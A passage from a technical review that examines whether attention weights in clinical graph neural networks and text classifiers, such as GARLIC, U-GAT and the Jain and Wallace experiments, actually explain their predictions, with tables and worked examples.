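| Fixed co-occurrence links ($P$) | 0.580 | 19.5% | 0.736 | 0.895 |
| Fixed random links | 0.564 | 18.4% | 0.726 | 0.894 |
| Deep network without a graph | – | 19.4% | 0.741 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.575 | 19.1% | 0.730 | 0.902 |
| Graph Convolutional Transformer | 0.597 | 21.8% | 0.750 | 0.912 |

On the artificial data, knowing the true links clearly helps, and the new model recovers some of that benefit. The eICU results give little support to Choi and colleagues' claim that readmission prediction evidently benefits from the hidden structure. Random links did almost as well as co-occurrence links, and the network without a graph beat both. The new model beat that network by 0.009, about as much as results varied between runs. For mortality, Choi and colleagues themselves conclude that the structure matters little.

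### How well the attention matched the true links

Using artificial data, Choi and colleagues could run a test that was not possible in the stroke and length-of-stay studies. They measured the KL divergence between the true links and each model's attention, averaged over its layers. A lower divergence means a closer match.

| Source of the weights | Finding links | Detecting a diagnosis–treatment link | Naming a hidden diagnosis |
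|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ alone | 8.48 | 8.48 | 8.48 |
| Graph Convolutional Transformer | 7.65 | 8.04 | 8.96 |
| Ordinary transformer | 19.63 | 14.32 | 15.18 |

The new model's attention matches the true links much more closely than the ordinary transformer's, but nearly all of the advantage comes from $P$. Training improved on $P$'s match by 10 percent in the first task and 5 percent in the second, but made it 6 percent worse in the third. The labels depend on the true links in the first two tasks but not in the third, and hospital labels such as "died" or "readmitted" would not depend on them either. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a model trained on clinical outcomes would learn better links than the co-occurrence counts already contain.

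The divergence is also an odd measure because it mainly penalizes weights near zero on true links, so spreading attention evenly scores well, as Choi and colleagues point out. The largest artificial visit has 151 nodes, and uniform attention over all of them would have a divergence of at most $\ln 151 \approx 5.0$. If the published figures are averages per node, uniform attention would score better than every model in the table. Choi and colleagues therefore also report how concentrated the attention is. On average, the ordinary transformer's attention was no more concentrated than the new model's, so greater concentration does not explain its worse match to the true links.

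The ordinary transformer still found links nearly as well as the network that used $P$, with an AUPRC of 0.575 compared with 0.580. Its final vectors contained information about the links that its attention map did not show, so someone reading only the map would have greatly underestimated what the transformer had learned.

Choi and colleagues claim that their model learns the hidden structure of a visit. The divergence tests this claim directly, though imperfectly, by checking whether the attention weights describe the data. Choi and colleagues did not alter the attention in a trained model to see whether its predictions changed, so their experiments do not show whether the weights explain those predictions.

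### Reading a graph with built-in links

An edge in this model can be strong because it is useful for the prediction task, or because the two codes often occur together and the penalty kept the weight near $P$. A plot of the attention weights looks the same in both cases. Subtracting $P$ from the later layers' attention would distinguish them, since only the difference can come from training on the task.

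The size of that difference depends on $\lambda$, which Choi and colleagues tuned for accuracy, choosing values from 0.02 for finding links to 50 for naming a hidden diagnosis in eICU. These values are not strictly comparable because the prediction losses differ between tasks, but a penalty of 50 leaves little room to depart from the prior. Edges that look sensible to a clinician in such a model may therefore only reflect the hospital's usual practice, as recorded in the prior.

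Conditional probabilities also tend to be high for common codes. If 90 percent of patients receive paracetamol, its probability is about 0.9 given almost any diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is the reason for prescribing it.

The mask can hide a dependence. Choi and colleagues hid one diagnosis and trained the model to predict it. The other diagnoses on the record are useful clues, and the ordinary transformer gave them most of its attention. In the new model, the mask blocks direct links between diagnoses, so heavy attention went to the visit node instead, which had collected information from the other diagnoses. Someone reading the edges would see that the hidden diagnosis depends on the visit and some treatments, but not which other diagnoses the model was using, however strongly it relied on them.

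### Later models built on the same idea

*DeepJ* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to patients with several hospital encounters. A code can receive information only from codes in the same or earlier encounters, so every arrow between encounters points forward in time. As in the earlier design, co-occurrence probabilities replace attention in the first layer, and a penalty ties each layer to the previous one.

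DeepJ's main change comes after the last attention layer. It treats that layer's attention as the patient's graph and passes it to a second network, which sorts the codes into groups called clinical modules. The model then bases its prediction on a weighted mixture of the modules. The displayed edges are therefore used in later computation, which is not true of every attention map. But they link vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so the node labels are no more reliable than in the model of Guo and colleagues.

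Li and colleagues tested the learned edges as a group by training a version that kept the co-occurrence probabilities in every layer. For deaths in intensive care in eICU, AUROC fell only from 0.893 to 0.886, and the confidence intervals overlap. For acute kidney injury at the University of Kansas Medical Center, it fell from 0.727 to 0.679. Learning new edges clearly helped with the second task, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any particular edge, because each version was trained separately.

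The evidence for individual edges consists of statistics and examples. The link from mechanical ventilation to cardiovascular symptoms appeared in about a third of the eICU graphs, with an average weight of 0.68. Li and colleagues cite medical literature for some links and describe the graphs as associations, not causes. They did not test how deleting edges would affect the predictions. The modules were also difficult to name. For one patient, Li and colleagues describe the green module first as a mixture of respiratory and cardiovascular symptoms and then as the mechanical ventilation module.

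Several members of the same group later used medical classification as the prior. *DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds summary nodes for the chapters of the ICD-9 diagnosis manual, such as diseases of the respiratory system. A mask lets each summary node take information only from itself and from diagnoses in its own chapter. In one case study, the respiratory node of a 59-year-old man gave more attention to chronic airway obstruction than to fluid around the lungs, and he later had further lung disease. The model set the weights among the respiratory codes, but the mask had already excluded all other diagnoses. The paper calls such outputs "readily interpretable by clinicians" and supports this with case studies.

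### A fixed graph and a frozen model

Rayas, Wang and Turaga (2026), in *MiGHT-EHR*, settle the edges before training begins. They put all the patients, visits, diagnoses, procedures and drugs in a hospital database into one graph, so it is neither a feature graph for one patient nor a pure patient graph. Visits link to whatever the record lists for them. Two medical codes get a link if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, according to

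$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{1}{-\ln p(a,b)}\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p$ is the share of visits that contain a code or a pair. The score is 0 for unrelated codes and 1 for codes that always occur together.

The score is low for pairs of codes that appear together mainly because both are common, as happens with paracetamol. Two codes that each appear in 90 percent of visits, and together in 82 percent, score 0.06, while two that each appear in 10 percent, and together in 2 percent, score 0.18. Rayas and colleagues keep pairs that score at least 0.10 and share at least five visits. This leaves 10 to 25 percent of the pairs that ever occur together, depending on the types of code.

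The network then learns attention within each type of link, across the types, and over a patient's earlier visits. It can give an existing link almost no weight but cannot add new ones, so a missing link between a drug and a diagnosis reflects the threshold of 0.10, not anything the network learned.

In MIMIC-III, the model reached an AUROC of 0.755 for mortality and 0.802 for readmission, compared with next best scores of 0.624 and 0.669. It did not lead on length of stay or drug recommendation. Two choices may have inflated its results. Rayas and colleagues picked the stage of training with the best results on the test data. They also omitted backward links between visits so that later visits could not inform earlier ones, but every visit has two-way links with its patient's node. Information from a later admission can therefore reach an earlier one in two steps, and the model has two message-passing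 layers. Unless the evaluation blocked this route, the model could use information from a readmission to predict that same readmission.

They froze the trained model and studied the vectors it produces for visits. They first checked whether similar vectors belong to patients with similar outcomes. In MIMIC-III, 92 percent of a visit's ten nearest neighbours shared its mortality outcome. In MIMIC-IV, a larger database, the figure was 97 percent, but it was already 97 percent before the network processed the graph, because fewer than 2 percent of the patients died.

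Rayas and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to detect groups of diagnoses from the frozen vectors. In MIMIC-III, circulatory disease was the easiest group to detect, with an AUROC of 0.785, and pregnancy and childbirth was the hardest, with 0.526. They attribute this order to clinical importance. In MIMIC-IV, however, pregnancy and childbirth was the easiest to detect, with 0.994. That group had 19,988 visits in MIMIC-IV, compared with 372 in MIMIC-III, so the amount of data may matter more than clinical importance.

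The last check compared predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. The mortality predictions for MIMIC-IV were far off, with an average gap of 0.46 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The researchers had balanced the numbers of deaths and survivors during training, which may have made the model predict far too many deaths. They warn against treating these outputs as risks without correcting them first.

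The paper concludes that the model's vectors preserve "clinically interpretable structure". The probes support a modest version of this claim, since they show that the vectors contain information about many diagnoses. They do not show that the model uses this information to predict an outcome. None of the checks involves the attention weights, so the paper gives no evidence that those weights explain predictions.

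### Irregular measurements in intensive care

Bedside signals are measured at different intervals. A monitor may record heart rate every hour while the laboratory measures lactate twice a day, so a table with one row per signal and one column per hour is mostly empty. In *GARLIC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a graph model for such tables and tested it on three collections of intensive care stays. Two come from public competitions run by PhysioNet, a repository of medical data.

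| Data | Stays | Signals | Empty cells | Outcome | AUROC of GARLIC | Next best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | 11,988 | 36 | 95% | Death in hospital | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| PhysioNet 2019 | 40,331 | 34 | 86% | Sepsis | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| MIMIC-III | 49,380 | 103 | 98% | Death in hospital | 0.901 | 0.892 |

GARLIC leads 15 other models on all three datasets, by about 0.01 to 0.015. For MIMIC-III, Wang and colleagues used all the measurements from a stay, which can include a dying patient's last hours. That score therefore does not show how early the model could warn a doctor.

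The model first fills the gaps. If $x_{\text{last}}$ is a signal's latest reading, $\bar x$ its average and $\Delta$ the time since the reading, the filled-in value is

$$\hat x = \gamma\,x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar x, \qquad \gamma = \exp\big(-\max(0,\,w\Delta + b)\big).$$

Each signal has its own learned $w$ and $b$, which start at 0.1 and 0. At those starting values, if a lactate reading was 4 and the average is 2, the estimate moves towards the average, reaching 3.2 after five hours and 2.3 after twenty. A flag marks whether each value was measured or filled in, and a separate small network for each signal turns the value and its flag into a vector.

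Next, an attention layer summarises each signal's last few hours. If the rows of $\bar E_t$ are these summaries at hour $t$, the graph mixes them by

$$H_t = W_\tau\,\bar E_t .$$

$W_\tau$ has one entry for each ordered pair of signals, where $\tau$ is the length of the time window. These entries are the same for every patient, the formula allows them to be negative, and they need not sum to 1, so they are not edge attention, despite the model's name. A penalty on their size pushes many of them towards zero. The model also has to reconstruct the observed readings from the mixed vectors, so the graph is used for both reconstruction and prediction.

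A second attention layer then weights the signals at each hour and adds them up. A recurrent network processes the hourly results in order, a third attention layer weights the hours, and a classifier makes the prediction.

### From weights to the importance of a reading

Wang and colleagues calculate importance by tracing the weights backwards. Suppose blood pressure has 20 percent of the attention at hour ten, and hour ten has 5 percent of the attention over time. The product is 0.01. If the graph entry from heart rate to blood pressure is 0.5, heart rate receives 0.005 through that link, and the first attention layer's weights divide this among the recent hours. They add up a signal's scores over time to get its overall importance, and use the entries of $W_\tau$ as the importance of the edges.

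They call the result "fully consistent with the model's forward computation". The calculation follows the same route, but like the interaction score of Guo and colleagues, it uses only the weights and leaves out the vectors they multiply. It also skips the recurrent network, whose vector at hour ten contains information from all the earlier hours. The calculation assigns the attention on hour ten only to readings from that hour and the few before it.

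The last step divides the importance of values filled in for empty cells equally among the real readings of the same signal. Since most cells are empty, the redistributed importance can easily make up most of a reading's score.

It may also explain why, in Wang and colleagues' four case studies, readings of rarely measured signals had much higher scores than readings of common ones. They attribute this to the model relying more heavily on sparse events, but they also report that the signals' total scores differed by only about 5 to 10 percent. If heart rate has 48 readings, lactate has two, and their total scores are equal, the average lactate reading must score 24 times as high as the average heart rate reading, regardless of how the model uses either signal.

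The nearly equal totals are puzzling because the attention over signals evidently matters on the 2012 data. When the researchers replaced it with equal weights and retrained the model, AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.747. Perhaps the attention shifts between signals from hour to hour and evens out over a stay. If so, a bar chart of signal importance would not show the hourly shifts that the predictions depend on.

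### Keeping the top half and the bottom half

Unlike the other models in this family, GARLIC has gone through a deletion test of its importance scores. Wang and colleagues removed half of each patient's data in three ways, keeping the half with the highest scores, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They trained a new model on each reduced dataset and did the same for older attention models, including RETAIN, a well-known model for health records. These are the AUROCs on the two PhysioNet datasets:

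| Data kept | GARLIC, 2012 | GARLIC, 2019 | RETAIN, 2012 | RETAIN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.781 |
| Top half | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Random half | 0.747 | 0.847 | 0.729 | 0.691 |
| Bottom half | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.762 | 0.733 |

In both datasets, GARLIC did best with the half it scored as most important and worst with the half it scored as least important. RETAIN did better with its lower-scored half than with a random half, which shows that importance scores can fail this test. Passing it is therefore better evidence than case studies or a clinician's approval.

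Wang and colleagues also report that the top half is statistically equivalent to the full data, but they counted two AUROCs as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.05. That margin is more than three times GARLIC's largest lead over the next-best model. "Equivalent" is a fair description for the 2012 data, where AUROC fell by 0.008, but a generous one for the 2019 data, where it fell by 0.03.

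The retraining in *GARLIC*'s trials makes it hard to conclude that they validate the "fidelity" of the importance scores, although the abstract on the conference page presents them that way. Retraining has a sound purpose, because a model that has only seen complete records may behave erratically when half the readings are missing. But the new model can learn to use whatever remains, so its accuracy shows how much information the kept readings contain about the outcome, not whether the original model used them. Deleting readings from the original model's input would test that more directly, though it would give the model unusual records.

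A simpler ranking that ignored attention and preferred rarely measured signals might also do well. If the researchers ranked readings by their final scores, the top half would contain most of the rare laboratory tests, and the bottom half would be largely repeated vital signs. Dropping every second heart rate reading loses little, because neighbouring readings are similar, whereas dropping the only lactate reading loses all the information about lactate. Comparing the scores with the simpler ranking would show how much the attention adds.

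### Edges that change from run to run

The paper also presents the graph's edges as built-in explanations, but the deletion test does not cover them. Retraining without the graph lowered AUROC from 0.864 to 0.847 on the 2012 data and from 0.910 to 0.884 on the 2019 data. The graph as a whole is therefore useful, but this result does not show which edges matter.

Wang and colleagues found that the edges changed with the random starting point of training. They explain that many sparse graphs can reconstruct the readings about equally well, and describe the learned graph as a tool for the task rather than a map of the body. This interpretation is sensible, and it limits what a doctor could learn from any single graph. They averaged the graphs from five training runs to get a more stable graph. None of the five models uses this averaged graph, so it cannot faithfully explain a prediction by any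 one of them.

They then asked five language models to judge 16 edges from the averaged graph, such as the one from systolic blood pressure to body temperature. Each model rated between 11 and 14 of them reasonable and at most one unreasonable. The instructions were lenient, since an edge counted as reasonable if any direct, indirect or partial mechanism could support it. Like Guo and colleagues in their literature search, the researchers included no random edges for comparison. They acknowledge that medical experts still need to check the graph.

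The case studies of individual patients are also a weak test. For a patient who died, GARLIC highlighted unstable blood pressure, which fits the outcome. For a patient without sepsis, it highlighted ordinary readings around hour 21. Wang and colleagues concede that they do not know why it highlighted those hours over other stable ones, but they still call the result clinically meaningful because stable readings are evidence against sepsis. If both abnormal and normal readings count as sensible, almost any highlighted reading will seem plausible.

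## When the nodes are patients: attention as a list of similar cases

Doctors often judge a new patient by comparing them with earlier ones, and patient graphs use the same idea. The attention weights give the doctor a list of earlier cases instead of a list of variables. This list looks easy to check because the doctor can open the earlier patients' files.

In *U-GAT*, Keicher, Burwinkel and colleagues (2021) describe a model of this kind from the first wave of COVID-19. It predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care or a ventilator, and which will die. They published a journal version, *Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction*, in 2023.

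### How U-GAT links a new patient to earlier ones

The main data come from 132 patients at a Munich hospital, of whom 53 went to intensive care, 38 needed a ventilator and 19 died. Each patient has a chest CT scan and 14 clinical values, such as age, oxygen saturation and blood test results. An image network outlines the healthy and diseased parts of the lungs in the scan, and the model calculates each part's share of the lungs.

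The distance between patients $i$ and $j$ combines these lung shares with the clinical values:

$$\omega(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_l w_l^2\,(f_{i,l} - f_{j,l})^2}.$$

Here $f_{i,l}$ is patient $i$'s standardised value for variable $l$. The weight $w_l$ is the variable's mutual information with the outcome, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the intensive care outcome, the share of healthy lung has a weight of 0.244 and age has 0.087, so a difference of one standard deviation in healthy lung counts 2.8 times as much as the same difference in age. The graph links each patient to the seven nearest others.

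To make a prediction, the model places the new patient in a small graph with 18 neighbouring patients from the training data. Each node's vector contains scan features, the lung shares and clinical values. Two GAT layers with five heads each then pass information between the patients.

Because there are two layers, information can reach the new patient from a neighbour's neighbour. Keicher and colleagues therefore multiply the two layers' attention matrices, a simple case of a general rule for combining attention across layers:

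$$T = A^{(2)}A^{(1)}.$$

Row $i$ of each matrix contains the shares that patient $i$ takes from every patient.

Suppose a new patient has two neighbours, Ada and Ben, who are both linked to Carl. In the first layer, the new patient puts 40 percent of their attention weight on themselves and 30 percent each on Ada and Ben, while Ada and Ben each put 40 percent on themselves and 60 percent on Carl. In the second layer, the new patient puts 50 percent on themselves, 30 percent on Ada and 20 percent on Ben. Carl has the largest share over the two layers even though he is not a direct neighbour of the new patient. His share is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for Ada, 23 percent for Ben and 20 percent for the new patient.

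### Accuracy with and without attention

These are the average AUROCs for the Munich patients. All but the last model use the same frozen image network:

| Model | Intensive care | Ventilator | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without a graph | 0.687 | 0.741 | 0.502 |
| Weighted vote of the nearest neighbours | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.437 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.568 |
| U-GAT, image network frozen | 0.725 | 0.788 | 0.549 |
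| U-GAT, image network trained with the rest | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.586 |

Keicher and colleagues credit attention for U-GAT's better performance than GraphSAGE, a graph network without attention weights. The full U-GAT scores 0.053 higher at predicting intensive care. When both models use the same frozen image network, that lead shrinks to 0.035, and GraphSAGE is then slightly better at predicting death. Scores typically varied by 0.1 or more between runs because each test group had only about 26 patients. GraphSAGE also keeps a patient's own vector separate from the neighbours' vectors, so attention is not the only difference between the models.

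A random forest predicted intensive care better than the full U-GAT, with an AUROC of 0.774. Averaging four U-GAT models raised the U-GAT score to 0.770, but averaging random forests in the same way raised theirs to 0.781. Keicher and colleagues also tested U-GAT on 894 patients from a public dataset, where it scored 0.763, compared with 0.735 for a network that used only clinical data. They did not report GraphSAGE's score on that dataset.

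Only the 2021 version includes the neighbours' vote, which uses U-GAT's distance to find similar patients and predicts from their outcomes, giving closer patients more weight. If the neighbours who went to intensive care hold 60 percent of the weight, the predicted risk is 60 percent. The list of cases therefore fully explains the prediction, and each case's contribution is exact. This method was slightly better than the frozen U-GAT at predicting intensive care admission, but worse than guessing at predicting death.

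### High attention on patients who are not similar

For one test patient, Keicher and colleagues show that neighbours with the same outcome received high attention and those with the opposite outcome received less. The neighbours with the most attention were not always the most similar in their lung shares or clinical values. The researchers conclude that the network finds relevant patients through patterns more complex than similarity.

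Rocheteau, Tong and colleagues (2021) favour the opposite reading in *Predicting Patient Outcomes with Graph Representation Learning*. They linked 89,123 intensive care patients by shared diagnoses and illustrate their model with a 76-year-old man who had congestive heart failure after surgery. The neighbour that received the most attention also had heart failure, so they write that the model "behaves as we expect". But the attention layer computed its weights from vital signs and other repeated measurements, and the diagnoses only determined the links. The layer could therefore respond to the shared heart failure only through its effects on those measurements.

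Researchers have thus treated both attention to a similar patient and attention to a dissimilar one as signs of a sensible model. Each example is a single patient, so neither shows how often the pattern occurs.

U-GAT's high attention on dissimilar patients could also have less favourable explanations. Each model was trained on about 79 patients, so the 18 neighbours are nearly a quarter of those available, and some are bound to be poor matches. The two-step calculation can also move weight to a patient like Carl.

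A third explanation is that U-GAT uses the original GAT layer, whose attention is static, so a head cannot rank the neighbours by how much they resemble the new patient. Resemblance affects the list mainly through which patients are linked.

Static attention also makes the match in outcomes weaker evidence that a head identifies similar patients. A head that favours severely ill patients will favour them at every node. If the new patient later needs intensive care, the head seems to pick out similar cases, but it would favour the wrong group for a patient who recovers on the ward. Ruling this out would require reporting the pattern separately for patients with each outcome.

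### What a clinician can conclude from the list

U-GAT does not directly use earlier patients' outcomes when it predicts a new patient's risk. Its node vectors contain scans, lung shares and clinical values but no outcomes, so changing a neighbour's recorded outcome after training would not change the prediction. But a doctor who sees that the patient at the top of the list went to intensive care will probably assume that this outcome raised the new patient's predicted risk.

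The outcomes had their effect during training, when they shaped the distance weights and the network's parameters. Every training patient contributed to those, including the ones outside the new patient's small graph. Attention therefore covers only one way an earlier patient can influence a prediction, and a patient with zero attention may still have influenced it through training.

The list correctly shows how the network mixed the patients' vectors. It does not show whether a neighbour raised or lowered the predicted risk because, as in feature graphs, the weights omit the content of the messages. Removing one neighbour at a time and recomputing the risk would show this directly, but neither Keicher and colleagues nor Rocheteau and colleagues report such a test.

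Keicher and colleagues also suggest that doctors could look up how illness progressed in similar patients. The distance is more useful than attention for this because it ranks patients by a stated definition of similarity.

### The graph depends on a prior choice of similarity

Attention can only draw on patients who are already linked, directly or through others. When Keicher and colleagues defined similarity by age and sex alone, the AUROC for predicting intensive care was 0.573 on the validation data. Using all variables raised it to 0.733, and weighting them by mutual information raised it to 0.757. The best definition of similarity depended on the outcome, since the same kind of weighting lowered the AUROC for predicting death from 0.646 to 0.588.

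Bintsi, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Population-Graph Construction Methods and Graph Neural Networks*, tested this dependence more thoroughly. They estimated the ages of about 6,500 people from brain scans, using the same scan features with six different graphs. GAT's average error ranged from 4.07 years with the best graph to 5.38 with random links. An ordinary network that ignored the graph had an error of 3.73 years, and GraphSAGE's error stayed between 3.68 and 3.77.

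Static attention prevents a GAT head from learning to ignore unhelpful neighbours by having every node attend only to itself. If two people are linked, the one with the higher source score ranks first at both nodes, so the other person's node gives more attention to the neighbour than to itself. This may be part of the reason poor graphs hurt GAT's performance.

Researchers still define similarity in many ways. Rocheteau and colleagues scored patients as more similar if they shared diagnoses, especially rare ones, and less similar if they had long lists of diagnoses. They chose this score partly because the resulting graph looked best on inspection. *Bridging Graph and State-Space Modeling for Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay* (2025) offers three ways of comparing diagnosis codes. *HGASurv* (2026), a model that predicts survival, links patients by clinical variables but applies attention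 to vectors made from images and genetic data. A clinician who looked up a neighbour's clinical record would therefore see why the patients were linked, but the attention weight would come from other data.

An alternative is to learn the links during training, as *Latent Patient Network Learning for Automatic Diagnosis* (2020) proposed. Other models multiply a fixed similarity by a learned attention weight, as *APC-GNN++* (2025) does for diabetes and *Federated Semi-Supervised Graph Neural Networks with Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) does for diabetes in pregnancy. In such a model, a neighbour with attention of 0.9 and similarity of 0.3 has a combined weight of 0.27, while one with attention of 0.5 and similarity of 0.8 has a combined weight of 0.40, so a list ranked by attention alone would put them in the wrong order.

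### Heart failure at the next visit

In *Graph Neural Networks for Heart Failure Prediction* (2024), Boll, Amirahmadi and colleagues used a graph transformer to predict whether patients would have heart failure at a later hospital visit. Their graph contains 4,760 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,062 (22 percent) had heart failure. They averaged ready-made vectors for each patient's diagnosis, procedure and drug codes, then linked each patient to the three others with the most similar averages. Boll, Byttner and Recamonde-Mendoza published a shorter version of the paper in 2025.

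| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 0.793 | 0.517 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.782 | 0.548 |
| Random forest | 0.776 | 0.513 |
| GAT | 0.754 | 0.493 |

The graph transformer has the highest AUROC, but GraphSAGE beats GAT on both measures, the reverse of the result for intensive care in Munich. The scores come from one test set of 214 heart failure patients. Boll and colleagues acknowledge that a random forest might need less computation, and they argue for the graph partly on the grounds that it is interpretable.

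One study compared attention across four groups of patients, according to whether the model predicted heart failure and whether it was right. Correct and incorrect predictions of heart failure had similar attention patterns, and so did correct and incorrect predictions of no heart failure. The patterns therefore follow the model's prediction, which is weak evidence that attention is related to what the model does. But for the same reason, a doctor could not use the pattern to spot a mistake.

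Boll and colleagues then looked at one random patient from each group. They attribute the false alarm partly to high attention on neighbours with heart failure. For the correctly identified patient, attention on the neighbours was minimal, and they conclude that the model relied mainly on the patient's own record. If so, the list of similar cases would explain very little of that prediction. They did not test these explanations by removing neighbours, and they note that using attention for interpretation needs further investigation.

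The neighbours may also differ from the past cases a doctor would have in mind. From the start, the graph included the validation and test patients, who make up 40 percent of the total, so a neighbour could be someone whose outcome the model was not trained on. This design also makes it hard to add a new patient after training, a problem that *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes as not fully resolved. U-GAT avoids this problem by linking each new patient to the training patients at prediction time.

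### From cases back to variables

An attention weight on an earlier patient shows how much the model draws on that patient, but not why. If a model takes 30 percent of its information from a 70-year-old man with diabetes and damaged lungs, the weight does not show whether his age, his diabetes, his lungs or something else mattered.

Boll and colleagues had to use other methods to study variables. They retrained the model, leaving out one type of code at a time, and AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.770 without drugs, 0.776 without diagnoses and 0.783 without procedures. Like the retraining tests of GARLIC, this does not show how the original model used the data. They also counted the most common codes in each of the four groups. Hypertension was the most frequent diagnosis in all of them, but a diagnosis can be common among patients without the model relying on it.

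Measuring a variable's effect on one prediction is harder in a patient graph, because the variable can affect the prediction in two ways. In U-GAT, a higher share of healthy lung changes the new patient's own vector and may also change which neighbours the patient is linked to. A method such as SHAP would have to rebuild the links for every altered record, or it would miss the second effect.

If the graph also includes diagnoses as nodes, attention can again rank variables. Han, Ramamurthy and colleagues did this in a model of epilepsy after brain injury, presented at a conference in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Graph attention network with comorbidity connectivity embedding for post-traumatic epilepsy risk prediction*. The data cover about 1.7 million people with a brain injury, of whom 102,687 (6 percent) developed epilepsy. Links between patients and diagnoses include timing information,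 and links between diagnoses connect conditions that occur together.

The model reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best conventional model, a random forest. Han and colleagues then ranked the nodes by attention and reported that the ranking identified clinically relevant predictors, which is evidence only that the ranking is plausible.

The length of a patient's record could also distort such a ranking. If a patient's diagnoses share the attention equally, each gets 50 percent in a record with two diagnoses and 5 percent in a record with 20. Averaging these shares over patients would favour diagnoses that tend to appear in short records. A fair test would be to delete a highly ranked diagnosis from the patients who have it, delete an equally common but lower-ranked one from a similar group, and compare how much the predicted risks change.

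## The 2019 experiments on attention as explanation, and the replies

Language researchers were already running deletion tests of this kind on text classifiers in 2019, before most of the clinical graph models appeared. They disagreed about whether attention explains a prediction. A few of the classifiers were applied to hospital notes.

Most of these classifiers work in three steps. An encoder turns each word into a vector $h_t$, an attention layer gives each vector a share $\alpha_t$, and a final layer converts the weighted sum into a probability:

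$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

This attention pools many vectors into one, so its closest counterpart in a feature graph is node attention. The encoder was usually a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, so the vector for "insulin" also contained information from the words around it.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the database that Guo and colleagues later used. The summaries are free text of about 2,000 words each, not tables. One model predicted whether a summary had the billing code for diabetes, and another predicted whether a patient's anaemia was acute or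 chronic.

"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention with two other measures. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a word's input, computed with the attention held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. The table gives the average Kendall correlation between the ranking of words by attention and the ranking by each measure, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averaging encoder in the last column processes each word separately.

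| Predicted class | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not diabetic | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetic | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.38 means that the two rankings put 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance, and a correlation of 0.81 means about 90 percent. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent encoders do worse because each attention weight applies to a vector that already combines information from many words, but researchers display that weight on a single word.

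Some of the agreement for the averaging encoder follows from arithmetic. Write $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for a word's content and $f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$ for the output before the final function. If the words don't mix, deleting word $t$ changes the output by

$$f_{-t} - f = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(f - c_t).$$

A word with a tiny weight can hardly have a large effect, so the two rankings are bound to agree somewhat. Both comparisons also ignore the direction of each word's effect, so even a correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that the words with the most attention support the prediction.

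Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the word vectors. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", yet shuffling them typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the probability by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that moved the attention to "was" and gave the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

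They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For example, if some words hold 60 percent of the attention and all of it moves to words that had none, the divergence is 60 percent of the maximum. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum.

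The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model labelled a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only modestly different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words identify these patients. For patients labelled as not diabetic, there is no such evidence, and the search easily found very different weights.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

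Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention identifies the important vectors entering the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model again. They used product, film and business reviews, and questions sorted by topic, with five or ten classes in each dataset.

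Erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, which supports using attention as a guide to importance. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed greatly in size. In models that apply attention to sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of texts. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts contain redundant evidence. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

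They therefore erased attention weights from largest to smallest until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few erasures. They compared this order with a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight.

The attention order usually did better than the random order but often did much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ordering words by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better than using the gradient alone. Liu and colleagues later found that this product also corrects most of the errors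 in direction.

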